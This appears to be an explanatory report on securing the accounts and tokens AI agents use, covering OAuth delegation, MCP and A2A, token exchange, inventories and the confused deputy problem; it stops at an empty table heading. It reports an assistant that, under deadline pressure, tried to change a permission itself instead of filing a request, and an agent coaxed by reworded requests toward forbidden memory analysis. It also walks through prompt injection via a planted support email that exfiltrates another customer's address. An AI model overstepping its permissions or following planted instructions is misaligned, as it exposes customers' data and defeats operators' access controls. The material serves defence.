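# Security risks of the machine accounts that connect AI agents to applications and to each other

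## What an agent account is and how it reaches other software

An AI agent is a program in which a language model decides what to do next and then does it in other software, such as opening a mailbox, looking up a customer or changing an order. Those applications require some proof of who is calling before they respond. An agent account is any account, key or token through which an AI agent acts on other software. The agent may have the account to itself or borrow it from a person. A credential is anything that proves the account's identity or authority, such as a password, an API key (a long secret string that a program sends with its requests), a certificate or a token. These accounts have no settled name. Standards bodies and security firms use "agent identities" or "non-human identities", while IT Brew's *Synthetic identities are the next step for security in an agentic age* uses "synthetic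 identities".

An agent's account attracts attackers because it gives access to other applications and their data. Unlike older machine accounts, it belongs to a program that takes direction from text, much of it written by strangers. A thief can copy the account's credential, an attacker can plant instructions where the agent will read them, or the agent itself can misuse the account by going beyond its task.

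A hypothetical firm sells kitchen equipment by post. Its support agent reads an inbox of 12,000 messages, looks customers up in a 40,000-record database that another company runs, queries a parcel carrier's agent for parcel locations, and replies to customers. On a normal day it needs about 300 of those records, less than one per cent. The account's reach is everything someone misusing it could read or change, whether or not the task needs it. Here that means all 40,000 records and the whole inbox.

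### Beside a person's account and a service account

A person's account belongs to someone who can answer for what happened in it. If a database log shows that a firm's head of support opened a record, the firm can ask her why. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) traces this to the basis of human identity, which is a body that persists and a legal system that attaches duties to it. An agent's identity rests on a model, its operator's standing instructions, a list of tools and some credentials. The operator can change any of these at any time and can run a hundred copies at once. The agent has no legal standing, so its authority always comes from a person or an organisation.

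A service account belongs to a program, such as a nightly job that copies a firm's orders into its accounting system, rather than to a person. Service accounts were designed for software that does only what its programmers wrote. When one does something strange, either someone has stolen the credential or the code is wrong, and the firm can read the code to find out which.

Many firms give their agents accounts of this kind. Okta's *AI agents are not service accounts* (2026) describes teams that give an agent a service account or a shared API key because it works and lets the project ship. Okta sells identity products, including one for agents, so it benefits if the problem looks serious. But its central point doesn't depend on vendor data. An agent that reads a file containing the words "delete the archive" may delete the archive, while a backup job that copies the file would only copy the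 words.

The text an agent reads can change how it uses its authority without changing its credential. Otsuka and colleagues add that the same model can produce different outputs from the same input, so a credential that verifies what an agent is cannot guarantee what it will do. Part of the problem is the form of the instructions. South (2025) points out in *Identity Management for Agentic AI* that ordinary software receives button clicks and completed forms, which record fairly clearly what the user wanted, while an agent has to work out what its user has authorised from a forwarded email thread or a scanned invoice.

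Okta reports a demonstration in which an agent with read-only access investigated a server. When testers asked it to read a protected password file, the agent recognised the request as out of bounds. When they asked it to analyse the memory of a running process, which sounds like ordinary forensic work, it agreed after a few attempts, but an operating system rule still blocked the action. This was one vendor's test of one agent, so it doesn't show how often repeated requests persuade agents in this way.

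People also follow planted instructions, which is why phishing works. Firms wrongly treat agent accounts as service accounts because the two look the same in every list and log.

Researchers disagree about how much new machinery this requires. Otsuka and colleagues argue that identity systems for agents need to be designed from first principles. South treats the agent as an ordinary client application and finds that existing standards work well inside one organisation with a user present, but less well when agents cross company boundaries or run unattended. The two positions are closer than they sound, because Otsuka and colleagues also accept that OAuth, the main existing standard, can handle a single delegation of authority from a person to an agent. The support agent's database lookup involves only that one delegation, but its dealings with the carrier's agent are harder to handle.

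### One request, from consent to log entry

OAuth is the standard by which a person or company lets one application act on another without handing over a password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) describes the problems that would arise if Marta gave the agent her database password instead: the application would have to store the password, it would gain far more access than it needs, and she could cut it off only by changing the password, which would also cut off every other application that relies on it. The 2012 text remains the published version. *The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026), a revision that was still a draft in October 2026, incorporates the security advice issued since then. Under that draft, the support agent gets access to the customer database as follows.

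1. Marta clicks "connect" in the agent's settings. The agent's software sends her browser to the database company's authorization server, the machine that issues tokens, with the agent's identifier and the scope it is asking for. A scope is the set of named permissions that a token will carry. The agent asks to read customer records and not to change them.
2. Marta signs in at that server, with her password and whatever second factor the database company demands, and consents. The agent never handles her password.
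3. The server sends her browser back to the agent's software with an authorization code. The code is a voucher, worth nothing at the database itself. The draft recommends that it expire within ten minutes, and it works once.
4. The agent's software sends the code directly to the authorization server, along with proof that it is the same software that began the exchange. It receives an access token, the short-lived credential that it will present with each request, and usually a refresh token, a longer-lived one that it can trade for new access tokens.
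5. A customer writes to ask where her casserole dish has got to. The model picks "look up customer" from its list of tools and fills in her email address. A connector, the software between an agent and one application, turns this into a request to the database and attaches the access token.
6. The database checks that the token is valid, that it has not expired and that its scope covers the request. It returns the record.
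7. The database writes a log entry: 10:42, support agent, on behalf of Marta, read record 18204.
8. When the access token expires, the agent's software presents the refresh token to the authorization server and receives a new one. Marta has no part in this.

Hardt and colleagues let the server that issues a refresh token decide how long it lasts. One option they give is to keep extending the token's expiry for as long as the application uses it. Marta consented only once, but an agent that works every day could use such a token to go on reading records long after she has forgotten the consent screen.

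The scope can also be broader than the agent needs. OAuth provides a way to request scopes and attach them to tokens, but each application's owner decides what the permissions are. If the narrowest permission the database company offers is "read customers", the least Marta can grant the agent is a token for all 40,000 customer records, though it needs only 300 a day.

The log entry names both the agent and Marta only because the token identified them both. This is called delegation, in which the agent acts for someone while remaining identifiable as itself. If the agent had borrowed Marta's own login, which is impersonation, the log would show only Marta, and nobody could later tell her work from the agent's. An agent can also act without a person's involvement through OAuth's client credentials grant. Its software authenticates as itself and receives a token for access arranged beforehand,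 and the log then names only the agent. In all three cases, the database's log omits the customer's email that led the agent to open the record.

### What MCP and A2A do

The connector in step 5 could be custom code for one agent and one database, but increasingly it follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI applications with external systems (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). An MCP connector presents an application's functions to the model as tools, each with a description, so that any agent that supports the protocol can use them. In the July 2026 version, each request is self-contained and includes the tool's name, the arguments and the identity of the calling software (Model Context Protocol, 2026, release announcement). The tool's name also appears in a header, so a gateway between the agent and the connector can allow or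 refuse the call without reading the rest of the request. MCP's developers report nearly half a billion downloads a month of their main software kits. That figure measures installations, not users, but South also ranks MCP ahead of its rivals in adoption.

A2A, short for Agent2Agent, is a protocol that agents use to find each other and pass each other tasks. Google launched it in April 2025, and the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) claims that over 150 organisations back it. In the parcel example, the carrier publishes an agent card, which describes what its agent can do, how to reach it and what security it requires. The firm's agent reads the card and asks the carrier's agent to find the parcel.

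*Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem* (Jones and Blount, 2026) distinguishes the two protocols by the caller's relationship to what it calls. A tool has a described input and output, and the caller controls the connection. A remote agent decides how to do the work, can take several turns and can come back with questions. The carrier's agent might ask for a postcode, or consult three depots and answer the next day, and the firm cannot see what happens in between. The firm's agent gets back text from a system that another company controls, and it will read that text much as it reads the inbox.

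### Three abuses, as the database receives them

In step 6 the database made three checks: validity, expiry, scope. Every one of the abuses below passes all of them.

Suppose first that a thief copies the access token from the machine on which the agent runs. Most access tokens are bearer tokens, which anyone who holds them can use. If the agent has its own secret, the thief also needs that secret to use a stolen refresh token, but both may well be stored in the same configuration file. The thief's requests reach the database with a valid token and a permitted action. They probably come from an unfamiliar network address, and requests for thousands of records would be easier to notice, but a patient thief will request only a few dozen a day during office hours. The agent's own records would reveal the theft because they contain no matching calls, but the database company does not have those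 records.

An attacker can also misuse the agent without stealing its credential. Suppose someone writes to the support inbox as a customer, and the message contains instructions to look up a different customer and include her home address in the reply. This is prompt injection, in which an agent reads instructions planted in text and follows them as if its user had given them. If it works, the database receives a request for one record, with the usual token and from the usual network address, at a normal hour, as one of the day's 300 requests. The mail provider carries what looks like an ordinary reply to a customer. The evidence of the attack is the mismatch between the person who wrote and the person whose record the agent opened, and each application holds only half of that evidence.

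The third case has no attacker. A customer signs her message with a nickname, the search finds nothing, and the agent reads all 40,000 records to find her. As before, the token is valid and the address is correct. The agent has read more than 130 times as many records as on a normal day, so an alarm may well go off, and whoever responds will reasonably suspect theft.

So an attack may be less conspicuous in the log than an innocent action. The three kinds of incident also need different remedies, and replacing the credential fixes only one of them. It shuts out a thief, at least until he steals the new credential. It doesn't stop planted messages, because the agent will use the new credential to read the next one, and it doesn't keep the agent from searching too widely.

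### The confused deputy

The second case predates language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Hardy called the account "nearly true", with inessential details changed. A compiler, the program that turns a programmer's text into something the machine can run, was stored in a directory called SYSX. Anyone who used the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on its own use in a file in SYSX, so the staff gave it a special licence to write to any file in that directory.

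The company's billing file was also in SYSX. A user learned its name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for his debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which found that the compiler had a licence to write in SYSX and let it overwrite the billing records with the debugging output. Hardy does not say whether the user meant harm, and the argument does not depend on it.

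He attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, the user who ran it and its licence, with no way to specify which it was using when it opened a file. A confused deputy is a program that someone induces to use its legitimate authority on their behalf, when they lack that authority themselves. The support agent fits this description closely.

| At Tymshare | At the invented firm |
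|---|---|
| The compiler | The support agent |
| The user who runs it | Whoever writes to the inbox |
| The file name he supplies | The instructions in his message |
| His own authority over his own files | A customer's claim to news of her own order |
| The licence to write anywhere in SYSX | The token that reads any of 40,000 records |
| The statistics file, the reason for the licence | The 300 or so records that the day's work needs |
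| The billing file | Another customer's record |
| The operating system, which checks the licence | The database, which checks the token |

The story also makes the contrast with service accounts less clear, because the compiler did only what its programmers had written and still destroyed the billing file. Ordinary software does have the advantage that its openings are finite. Hardy could pinpoint when the correct code became wrong, which was when the staff added the licence, although finding every affected spot meant examining each situation in which the compiler wrote a file. An agent has no such list of spots to examine, because any sentence it reads might be an opening.

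Hardy considered the obvious fixes. The compiler could refuse the name of the billing file, but SYSX held other sensitive files, and more would be added. It could refuse every name in SYSX, but some people had good reason to write there. The firm would have the same problem if it told its agent to open only the sender's record, since husbands write about their wives' orders and people ask about presents. Tymshare instead added a command that let the compiler declare which authority it was using, which worked until some programs needed more than two. This fix would also work poorly for an agent, for a different reason. The compiler's two kinds of writing were in separate pieces of code that a programmer could label, but the model takes in Marta's instructions and the stranger's message together and produces a single request.

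Hardy preferred to use capabilities, which are references that both identify a thing and authorise the holder to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for his own output file, the compiler would hold another for the statistics file, and nobody could reach the billing file by typing its name. The arrangement in the walk-through has the flaw Hardy criticised, because the token that authorises the request comes from Marta, while the email address that identifies the record may come from anyone.

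A capability design for the firm would give the agent, for each incoming message, a handle that opens only the sender's record. Even if the agent followed the stranger's instructions, it could not fetch any other record. But something other than the model would have to identify the sender before issuing the handle, and the database company would have to offer access to single records, which it may not do. The customer with the nickname would have to wait for a person to handle the request.

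## Finding the accounts and working out what each can reach

The kitchen equipment firm knows about its support agent because Marta connected it herself. It may well not know about the chatbot that a sales manager put together one afternoon, or the coding assistant on its web developer's laptop. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a taxonomy of identity problems in AI systems, attributes such gaps to business units and developers deploying agents outside the process that would have recorded an owner and prompted a security review. Periodic access reviews don't catch these agents either, because they rely on managers and employees to vouch for each person's access, and that procedure doesn't work for agents.

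### Where the accounts are

No single record lists every agent account, so the search has to cover both the applications and the computers and platforms that run agents. Each application can list the credentials it accepts, but that list usually doesn't show whether an agent or an ordinary program holds them. The computers and platforms show which agents exist, but not everything those agents can reach.

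| Where the account is | Example at the firm | Record that reveals it | What the record misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth grant in an application | Support agent's access to the customer database | The application's list of connected apps and their scopes | Whether the connected app is an agent |
| Key in a configuration file | Coding assistant's key to the web shop | Scans of staff computers and stored code; the shop's list of issued keys | Computers outside the scan |
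| Service principal in a cloud directory | Agent that writes a nightly stock report | The directory's list of programs, roles and sign-ins | Who answers for the program now |
| Agent built by business staff | Sales manager's chatbot | The building platform's administrator inventory | Agents on other platforms |

Finding OAuth grants is slow because someone has to look in every application, including those that staff signed up for without asking. Identity Defined Security Alliance's *New Research Shows AI Agents Are Outpacing Identity Security* (2026) describes one such grant at Vercel, a web hosting company. An employee adopted an AI tool, credential-stealing malware later hit the tool's vendor, and the OAuth token gave attackers a way into Vercel's internal systems.

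Configuration files are more scattered. Token Security's *The Agentic Pulse* reports an average of more than ten for each local agent (one that runs on an employee's own computer). Token Security sells software that finds agents, and its figures come from its customers. Microsoft Defender, a security product for company computers, can scan for agents and list each one it recognises with the device, the user, any connectors it detects and whether the agent acts without asking for approval. The scan covers only Windows computers enrolled in Defender.

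A local agent often has no account of its own and uses the employee's login. The web shop's list of keys and grants then has no entry for the agent, and the shop's log attributes the agent's actions to the developer. In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry association, more than two-thirds of organisations could not clearly distinguish an agent's actions from a person's. The survey had 228 responses, and Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for it and helped write the questions.

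A service principal is a program's entry in a cloud directory, the central list of who may sign in. Agents that run unattended on rented servers usually need one because they have no employee's login to use. The entry may be older than the agent. For example, if someone rewrote a stock report so that a language model produces it, the directory still shows the old name and role.

The platform's own inventory is the best record of agents that business staff build. The inventory for Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents without code, covers drafts as well as published agents and shows who created each one and how it identifies its users. Microsoft's security portal lists agents from several platforms together, but some of its discovery features require a separate licence. An empty list may only mean that the firm hasn't bought those features or switched them on.

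### What an inventory entry needs

Practitioners in *Agentic Explainability at Scale* (2026) agreed almost unanimously that an inventory must show which agents exist, who owns them, where they run and whether they are active. Roy Katmor, who heads the identity company Orchid, proposes recording five items in Help Net Security's *A five-part inventory for your AI agent credentials* (2026): owner and purpose, tools, credentials, effective authority, and behaviour in use. His list suits any program with an account, but an agent's entry also needs to show where the agent reads text that outsiders can write.

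| Field | The support agent's entry for the customer database |
|---|---|
| Owner | Marta, who approved the access |
| Purpose | Find the sender's record and answer questions about an order |
| Credential type and expiry | OAuth; access token lasts an hour; each use extends the refresh token, so there is no fixed end |
| Scopes | Read customers, all 40,000 |
| Connected applications | Customer database; the same agent also connects to the mail provider and the carrier's agent |
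| Sources of untrusted text | Support inbox, the carrier's replies, delivery notes that customers write into their own records |
| Last use | Today, according to the database's log |

Two of these fields, expiry and last use, are easy to fill in wrongly. A token that expires in an hour can still give long-term access if it comes with a refresh token, which can be used to get new ones. If an agent uses a person's login, "last use" shows the last time either of them used it, so an abandoned agent can appear active for years.

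The owner field causes more argument. Atwell (2026), in *1Password's research finds AI agent adoption is outpacing governance*, reports an online survey of 1,000 full-time staff at US firms with at least 250 employees, conducted between 26 May and 3 June 2026. Half worked in IT or security and half were developers or engineers. Asked who is held accountable in practice for what agents do, 24% named team or department leadership, 19% the person using the agent, 17% the company's leadership, 13% the security team and 5% the agent itself. Sixty-five percent thought someone other than the party they had named should be accountable.

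In Help Net Security's *Your AI agents can reach data no one approved* (2026), Jason Meller of 1Password ties an agent's access to the person who authorised it. 1Password is building a product that does this for each credential, so the view suits its business. It is still a good rule for an inventory, because somebody clicked "connect" or created the key, and the firm can usually find out who. The entry should also name the job role that takes over if that person leaves.

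### How many accounts nobody uses or watches

Token Security found that nobody had ever used 65.4% of the agentic chatbots in its customers' systems, but their access was still live. These chatbots are assistants, such as custom GPTs, that their creators have connected to company data or applications. Itamar Apelblat, Token Security's chief executive, says in Help Net Security's *AI agent intent is a starting point, not a security strategy* that business users often treat them as quick experiments. The connection is on a settings page behind a chat window, where people reviewing access won't look.

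The seller's interest is not the only reason for some caution about the figure. Token Security does not say how many firms or chatbots it covers, or how old the chatbots are, so one built yesterday counts as never used. The figure also applies to a minority of agents. The company classes 68.6% of its customers' agents as local, so at most 31.4% are chatbots, and the never-used ones make up at most about a fifth of all the agents it found.

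Machine accounts may be neglected for years. Cabra (2025), in *What 27 Million NHIs Taught Us About Identity Sprawl*, reports that 7.5% of the cloud machine identities Entro Security examined were between five and ten years old. Few of these could have been created for AI agents. The data came from customers of Entro, which sells tools for managing machine accounts, and Cabra expects less careful firms to do worse.

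Surveys also show what staff believe about their own firms. In 1Password's survey, agents were reportedly reaching data that nobody had approved at 41% of organisations, and a third of the IT and security respondents didn't know how many agents or other machine identities their company used. People who can't count their agents can hardly know everything those agents access, so the 41% is best read as the share of respondents who knew of a case or suspected one. A Cloud Security Alliance survey with 418 responses found unknown agents at 82% of enterprises, but Token Security commissioned, financed and helped to write it. All this evidence supports the claim that unlisted agents are common, but not any particular percentage, and nearly all of it comes from companies that sell products to address the problem.

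### Why the ratios of machines to people disagree

Companies that sell identity products often highlight the number of machine identities per person. CyberArk's *Machine Identities Outnumber Humans by More Than 80 to 1* (2025) gives 82, from a survey of 2,600 security decision makers at organisations with 500 or more employees. Entro counted 27 million machine identities in its customers' systems in the first half of 2025 and reported 144 per person. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Identity Security Landscape* (2026) gives 109, from a survey of 2,930 decision makers in March and April 2026.

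A survey of what managers report need not match a count taken at one seller's customers. Neither describes firms in general, and people who repeat the numbers often leave out that limit. Cabra says that Entro's data reflects its customer base, but *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) presents Entro's ratio of 144 to 1 as a global average that includes small firms. The ratio was 92 to 1 a year earlier, and a change in Entro's customers could account for some of the rise.

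What counts as an identity also varies. The support agent is one program with accounts in three places, and each account may have more than one token, so it could be counted as one identity, three or more. Palo Alto Networks counts service accounts, certificates, tokens and keys, and attributes 79 of its 109 machine identities per person to AI agents. At that rate, a firm of 1,000 people would have 79,000 agent identities and only 30,000 machine identities of all other kinds. The previous year's survey, which the same research firm conducted for CyberArk, found 82 machine identities per person. If both surveys were right and only a small part of that 82 were agents, the number of ordinary machine accounts per person would have fallen by more than half in a year. It seems more likely that respondents changed what they called an agent.

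The ratios also miss agents that use a person's login, because a directory lists those logins as human accounts. They count a token that can print parcel labels the same as one that can open 40,000 customer records.

### Calculating reach

On a normal day the support agent needs about 300 of the 40,000 records it can read, so its token gives access to about 133 times as many records as it needs. This ratio depends on the period measured, because the agent needs only one record for a single message but might have good reason to open most of the database over a year. A day or less is the fair period to use, because someone misusing the account could copy all 40,000 records in an afternoon.

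Access to the inbox can open other systems as well as the 12,000 messages. If a supplier once emailed a password for its ordering site and nobody has changed it since, anyone who can read the inbox can place orders in the firm's name. Old password-reset links matter less because they normally expire, but new ones are a serious problem. If the web shop sends resets for its administrator account to the support address, anyone who can read incoming mail can request a reset and take over the shop.

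So the calculation has to run in rounds. R₀ is everything the account can reach with its own permissions. R₁ is R₀ plus everything that can be reached through any other accounts R₀ gives access to. The rounds continue until one adds nothing new.

| Round | What opens it | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| R₀ | The agent's own credentials | 40,000 customer records and 12,000 messages to read; mail to send in the firm's name |
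| R₁ | The supplier's password; a reset link from the web shop | Orders on the firm's account; 90,000 past sales, prices and refunds in the shop |
| R₂ | A key on the shop's settings page | The firm's account with its payment provider |

The agent had permission only to read the database and to read and send mail, yet its account can be used to reach refunds within one round. A second factor on the shop's administrator account would put the shop, and everything reached through it, out of reach. The later rounds are also easier for a thief than for a misled agent, because a thief with the mail token can use his own browser, while the agent gets past R₀ only if it has a tool for opening links or signing in.

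Software can do part of this work. Microsoft publishes a search that starts from each local agent, goes to the computer it runs on, and follows links such as "has credentials of" and "can authenticate as" to anything the firm has marked as critical or sensitive. The search stops after three links. A map of permissions also doesn't show a password that somebody pasted into an email, so the firm still has to search the text itself.

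### Deciding which accounts come first

Token Security ranks agents by multiplying their access by their autonomy, which is how far they can act without approval. For planted instructions, it also helps to trace how data could get out. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) warns that retrieval, summarising and outside communication, each harmless enough alone, can together let data leak. To steal data by planting text, an attacker needs an agent that will read the text, an account that can reach valuable data, and a way to send that data out.

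| Account | Reach | Reads outsiders' text | Can send data out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support agent | Customer records, inbox, web shop, payment account | Yes, all day | Yes, by email |
| Coding assistant on the developer's login | Whatever the developer can open, including the live shop | Yes, web pages and downloaded code | Yes, over the internet |
| Sales chatbot | 40,000 customer records, to read and change | Only customers' delivery notes | No |
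| Stock-report agent | Stock levels | No | Only to staff |

The first two accounts have all three properties, so they should take priority. Which of the two comes first depends on how much the developer's login can reach. The last column should be read broadly, because an agent that can open any web address can send data out in the address itself.

Ranking the accounts twice is safer than multiplying scores for the three properties. One ranking uses all three properties, for the risk of planted instructions, and the other uses reach alone, for the risk of theft. Each account then takes the higher of its two ranks. Multiplying would give the sales chatbot a score of zero because it can't send anything out, but a thief who copied its key could read and alter every customer record without planting text or using the chatbot.

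Neither ranking captures a further problem with the chatbot. Its creator decided who may use it, and those users can get records through it that they couldn't open with their own logins. Token Security found that 28.8% of agentic chatbots were open to the whole organisation. If the sales manager's chatbot is one of them, a temporary warehouse worker can look up any customer's home address.

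## Choosing whose identity the agent acts under

A warehouse worker can use a sales chatbot to look up home addresses if the customer database checks only what the chatbot may read and the request doesn't show who asked. Whoever connects an agent to an application chooses whose name the application records and whose permissions it checks, often without realising they have a choice. The agent can use a key that several programs share, an employee's own login, an account of its own, or a token that names both the employee and the agent.

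Shared keys and borrowed logins seem to be common. Otsuka and colleagues cite an earlier publication in which 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared API keys and only 21.9% treat an agent as having an independent identity. If each organisation falls into just one group, about a third let their agents borrow people's logins. Otsuka and colleagues don't give the sample or the questions, so these figures are a rough guide at best. TechTarget's *Identity security for AI agents* reports on a survey of 400 security leaders by the analyst firm Omdia, in which a slight majority of identity leaders considered agents a distinct category of identity. The two findings are compatible, since people can hold that opinion without rebuilding connections that already work.

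### One record under four arrangements

At 10:42 the support agent opens record 18204. Marta set the agent up.

| Arrangement | What the log shows | What a thief gains | When Marta leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared key | Key 3 read record 18204 | Everything the key opens, until someone replaces it | Nothing changes, and any copy she kept still works |
| Marta's login | Marta read record 18204 | Everything Marta can open, wherever the login works | The agent stops, or the firm keeps a former employee's login alive |
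| Agent's own account | Support agent read record 18204 | Everything the agent's account can open | The agent carries on and needs a new owner |
| Delegated token | Support agent, on behalf of Marta, read record 18204 | What the token allows, until it expires | The server issues no more tokens, if it learns that she has gone |

Suppose the support agent, the sales chatbot and the nightly accounting job all use key 3. An odd request in the log could have come from any of them, or from a thief. *Back to the Future*, published by the US standards agency NIST in August 2026, explains that a static key doesn't prove identity, because any person or program with a copy can use it. When Marta leaves, the firm ought to replace key 3 in case she kept a copy, but cancelling it will stop all three programs until someone updates each of them. Microsoft, which sells identity software, reports that it already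 sees shared keys being abused where agents use them.

The shared credential may even be an administrator's. Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority* describes a test of a company assistant that could file requests for access. A tester mentioned that a dashboard's owner was away and that the deadline was the next day. Within seconds the assistant tried to change the permission itself instead of filing a request. On a shared administrator account such a change can succeed, and the log then shows an ordinary change by an administrator, without showing who wanted it.

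When an agent uses Marta's login, her name appears in the log even if she was away at the time. NIST describes people giving agents their personal and work logins as a common pattern. This undermines non-repudiation, the ability to prove who carried out an action so that they can't later deny it. The agent also gains access to whatever else Marta can open, such as her staff's appraisals. Sometimes an agent acquires a login that nobody planned to give it. MCP has a feature called elicitation, which lets an agent ask its user for more information mid-task, and NIST warns that the request might be for a password. MCP's documentation advises against using the feature for sensitive information.

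Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, rules out borrowed logins in Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents*. He distinguishes agents that do a job for the business from agents that do a task for one person. An agent that sorts support tickets works across every customer's tickets, so he would give it its own account, which could read the queue but change only routing and labels. An agent working for one person would also get its own identity, but each request would carry that person's identity too.

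By that test, Marta's consent was a poor basis for the support agent's daily work. The agent answers customers she has never heard of, and the log records 300 lookups a day under her name that she didn't ask for. If the agent had its own account, the log would be more accurate, and the account would still work after she left. But if her staff can also ask the agent questions, the log wouldn't show which of them asked. South notes that one agent can alternate between working independently and acting for a user. The support agent could therefore use its own account for the inbox and a delegated token whenever a member of staff gives it a task.

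Delegated access doesn't end automatically when the person who granted it resigns. If the firm closes Marta's login in its own directory but nobody tells the outside company that owns the database, the agent may still be able to use the refresh token she approved to get new access tokens.

### Exchanging two tokens for one

OAuth Token Exchange is a standard way to obtain a token that names both the user and the agent. The Internet Engineering Task Force published it in 2020 as RFC 8693. Suppose Marta asks her firm's support agent why a customer's order is late. The firm has arranged for the database company's authorization server to accept sign-ins from the firm's employees.

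1. Marta signs in to the support desk, the web page where staff give the agent work. The page's software receives a token that proves she has signed in.
2. The agent's software sends that token to the authorization server as the subject token. With it goes an actor token, which proves the agent's own identity. The request also names the application the agent wants to reach and the scope it wants.
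3. The server checks that both tokens are genuine and current, and that its rules allow this agent to act for Marta. RFC 8693 leaves those rules to whoever runs the server.
4. The server issues a new access token for use at the customer database.
5. The agent's software presents the new token with its request, and the database can write both names in its log.

Decoded, the new token might contain this:

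```json
{
  "iss": "database-login",
  "aud": "customer-database",
  "sub": "marta",
  "act": { "sub": "support-agent" },
  "scope": "customers.read",
  "exp": 1793616420
}
```

Each line is a claim, a statement that the server certifies by signing the token. The "iss" claim identifies the server that issued the token, and "aud" the application that should accept it. The "sub" claim, short for subject, identifies the person for whom the agent is acting, and "act", short for actor, identifies the agent making the request. The expiry time is given in seconds since the start of 1970 and corresponds to 10:47 on 2 November 2026, five minutes after the agent made its request. If the agent's software changed "marta" to another name, the signature would no longer match and the database would reject the token.

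The same standard also supports impersonation. If the agent's software sends only Marta's token, the server may return one that names her and has no "act" claim, so the database cannot distinguish the agent's request from her own. The log therefore may not name the agent even if the supplier uses token exchange. Someone has to decode a token to look for the claim, then check that the application records it, because an application that ignores "act" will log only Marta.

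A thief who copies this token can use it for at most five minutes, and can't use it on another machine if the server has tied it to the agent's. The short lifetime is awkward for work that continues after Marta has gone home. Otsuka and colleagues describe a companion standard for that case, Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication. The agent's software asks the identity provider for permission, and the provider sends a prompt to Marta's phone and issues a token once she approves. Otsuka and colleagues doubt that this can keep up with how fast agents act, and people who get too many prompts start approving them unread.

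### What both the person and the agent may do

Token exchange identifies both the agent and the person it acts for, but doesn't determine what the agent may do on that person's behalf. Thakker proposes limiting the agent to the intersection of their permissions, meaning actions that both are allowed to take. The authorization server or the application has to apply this rule.

The sales chatbot shows why one check is not enough. It may read and change customer records but not delete them. The warehouse worker may read delivery notes but not home addresses. The sales manager may do all of these things.

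| Request | Check the chatbot only | Check the person only | Check both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker asks for a delivery note | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Worker asks for a home address | Allowed | Refused | Refused |
| Manager asks for a record's deletion | Refused | Allowed | Refused |

Checking only the chatbot's permissions gives the worker data that the firm has forbidden him to see. This is the confused deputy problem again, except that the request comes from a colleague instead of a stranger. He doesn't need to plant instructions, and he may not even know that he shouldn't have the address. Checking only the person's permissions lets the chatbot do anything the manager can. A customer who planted instructions in a delivery note might then get a record deleted while the manager was using the chatbot. Refusing the chatbot's deletions would delay the manager by a minute, since he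 can delete the record himself.

The check has to happen before the data reaches the model. If the database returns the whole record and the chatbot is merely instructed to withhold the address, the worker can get it by persuading the chatbot to reveal it. A search index can cause the same leak. If the chatbot's software uses its own permissions to copy all 40,000 records into an index, it can answer questions from the copy without the database applying the worker's limits.

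The intersection also gives little protection when the person has broad access. Marta and the support agent are both allowed to read every customer record, so a token that names both still opens all 40,000. The stranger who writes to the inbox has no account at the database, so his lack of permission doesn't limit the token. A narrower token would help more. If the database company supports Rich Authorization Requests, an extension of OAuth, a token request can specify one action on one resource, such as reading record 18204.

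Choosing an identity is harder for an agent that serves several people at once. Suppose Marta and the warehouse worker share a chat channel with the support agent, and she asks for a customer's address. A token naming Marta and the agent permits the lookup, but the worker can read the reply too. To be safe, the agent would have to use only the permissions that it and everyone in the channel share, so one temporary worker would make it nearly useless to the rest. The agent could answer Marta privately, but it might later repeat what it remembers from that exchange to the worker. South reports that no popular protocol supports shared agents, because OAuth's designers had individual users in mind. Until one does, the firm can run separate agents, with separate memories, for groups with different access.

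### Agents that appear as users

Mail, calendar and chat systems often require every participant to be a user, so some directory products give agents full user accounts. The main example is Microsoft Entra Agent ID, which extends Microsoft's cloud directory to agents. As Microsoft described it in its preview in late 2025, an agent has its own identity, comparable to a service principal, which an administrator can pair with a user account. With the right licences, the account can have a mailbox, join groups and appear in Teams, Microsoft's chat program. The account has no password, and the agent's software gets tokens for it through the paired identity.

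This is better than lending the agent Marta's login. The agent's messages carry its own name, and it has no password that a thief could trick someone into revealing. But a mailbox gives outsiders a way to send the agent text. If the stock-report agent, until now one of the safer ones, had a mailbox open to the internet, it would read strangers' messages and could reply to them. The firm can prevent this by blocking outside mail, but someone has to remember to do so.

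Group membership can give the account access that nobody decided the agent should have. If an administrator adds the account to the "all staff" group so that it receives announcements, it may also gain access to every folder employees have ever shared with that group. People also tend to trust chat messages from a name in the company directory, so an attacker who controls the account can ask a colleague to open a file or approve a payment. The account's mailbox can receive confirmation links, so someone misusing the agent could register with other services in the firm's name.

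An agent that works through a web browser can act as a user without having its own account. When Marta signs in to the web shop and lets an agent operate the page, the shop receives clicks from her session. The agent has no separate token to carry a scope or an "act" claim, so the log shows only Marta. South warns that agents which control visual interfaces bypass the authorization that protects APIs. If the shop offers limited roles, the firm can create a second login with such a role and let the agent use only that login. This limits what the agent can do and records its actions under a separate name, but the log still doesn't show who gave the agent the task.

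Consumer services have less control because they don't choose which agents their customers use. In Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents*, John Fiske of the Kantara Initiative, an identity industry association, says one of the biggest risks is agents misrepresenting themselves as human users. NIST reports that the FIDO Alliance, the industry group behind passkeys, is in the early stages of exploring ways to give agents their own authenticators, tied to a user's identity. NIST expects people to keep sharing credentials unless the secure method is also easy to use.

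### NIST's ten tenets

NIST followed its August warnings on 27 October 2026 with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), which sets out ten principles. Booth and two NIST colleagues wrote them with Tom Clancy of MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* condenses them into a few requirements, which the firm could apply as follows.

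| What the tenets require | At the kitchen equipment firm |
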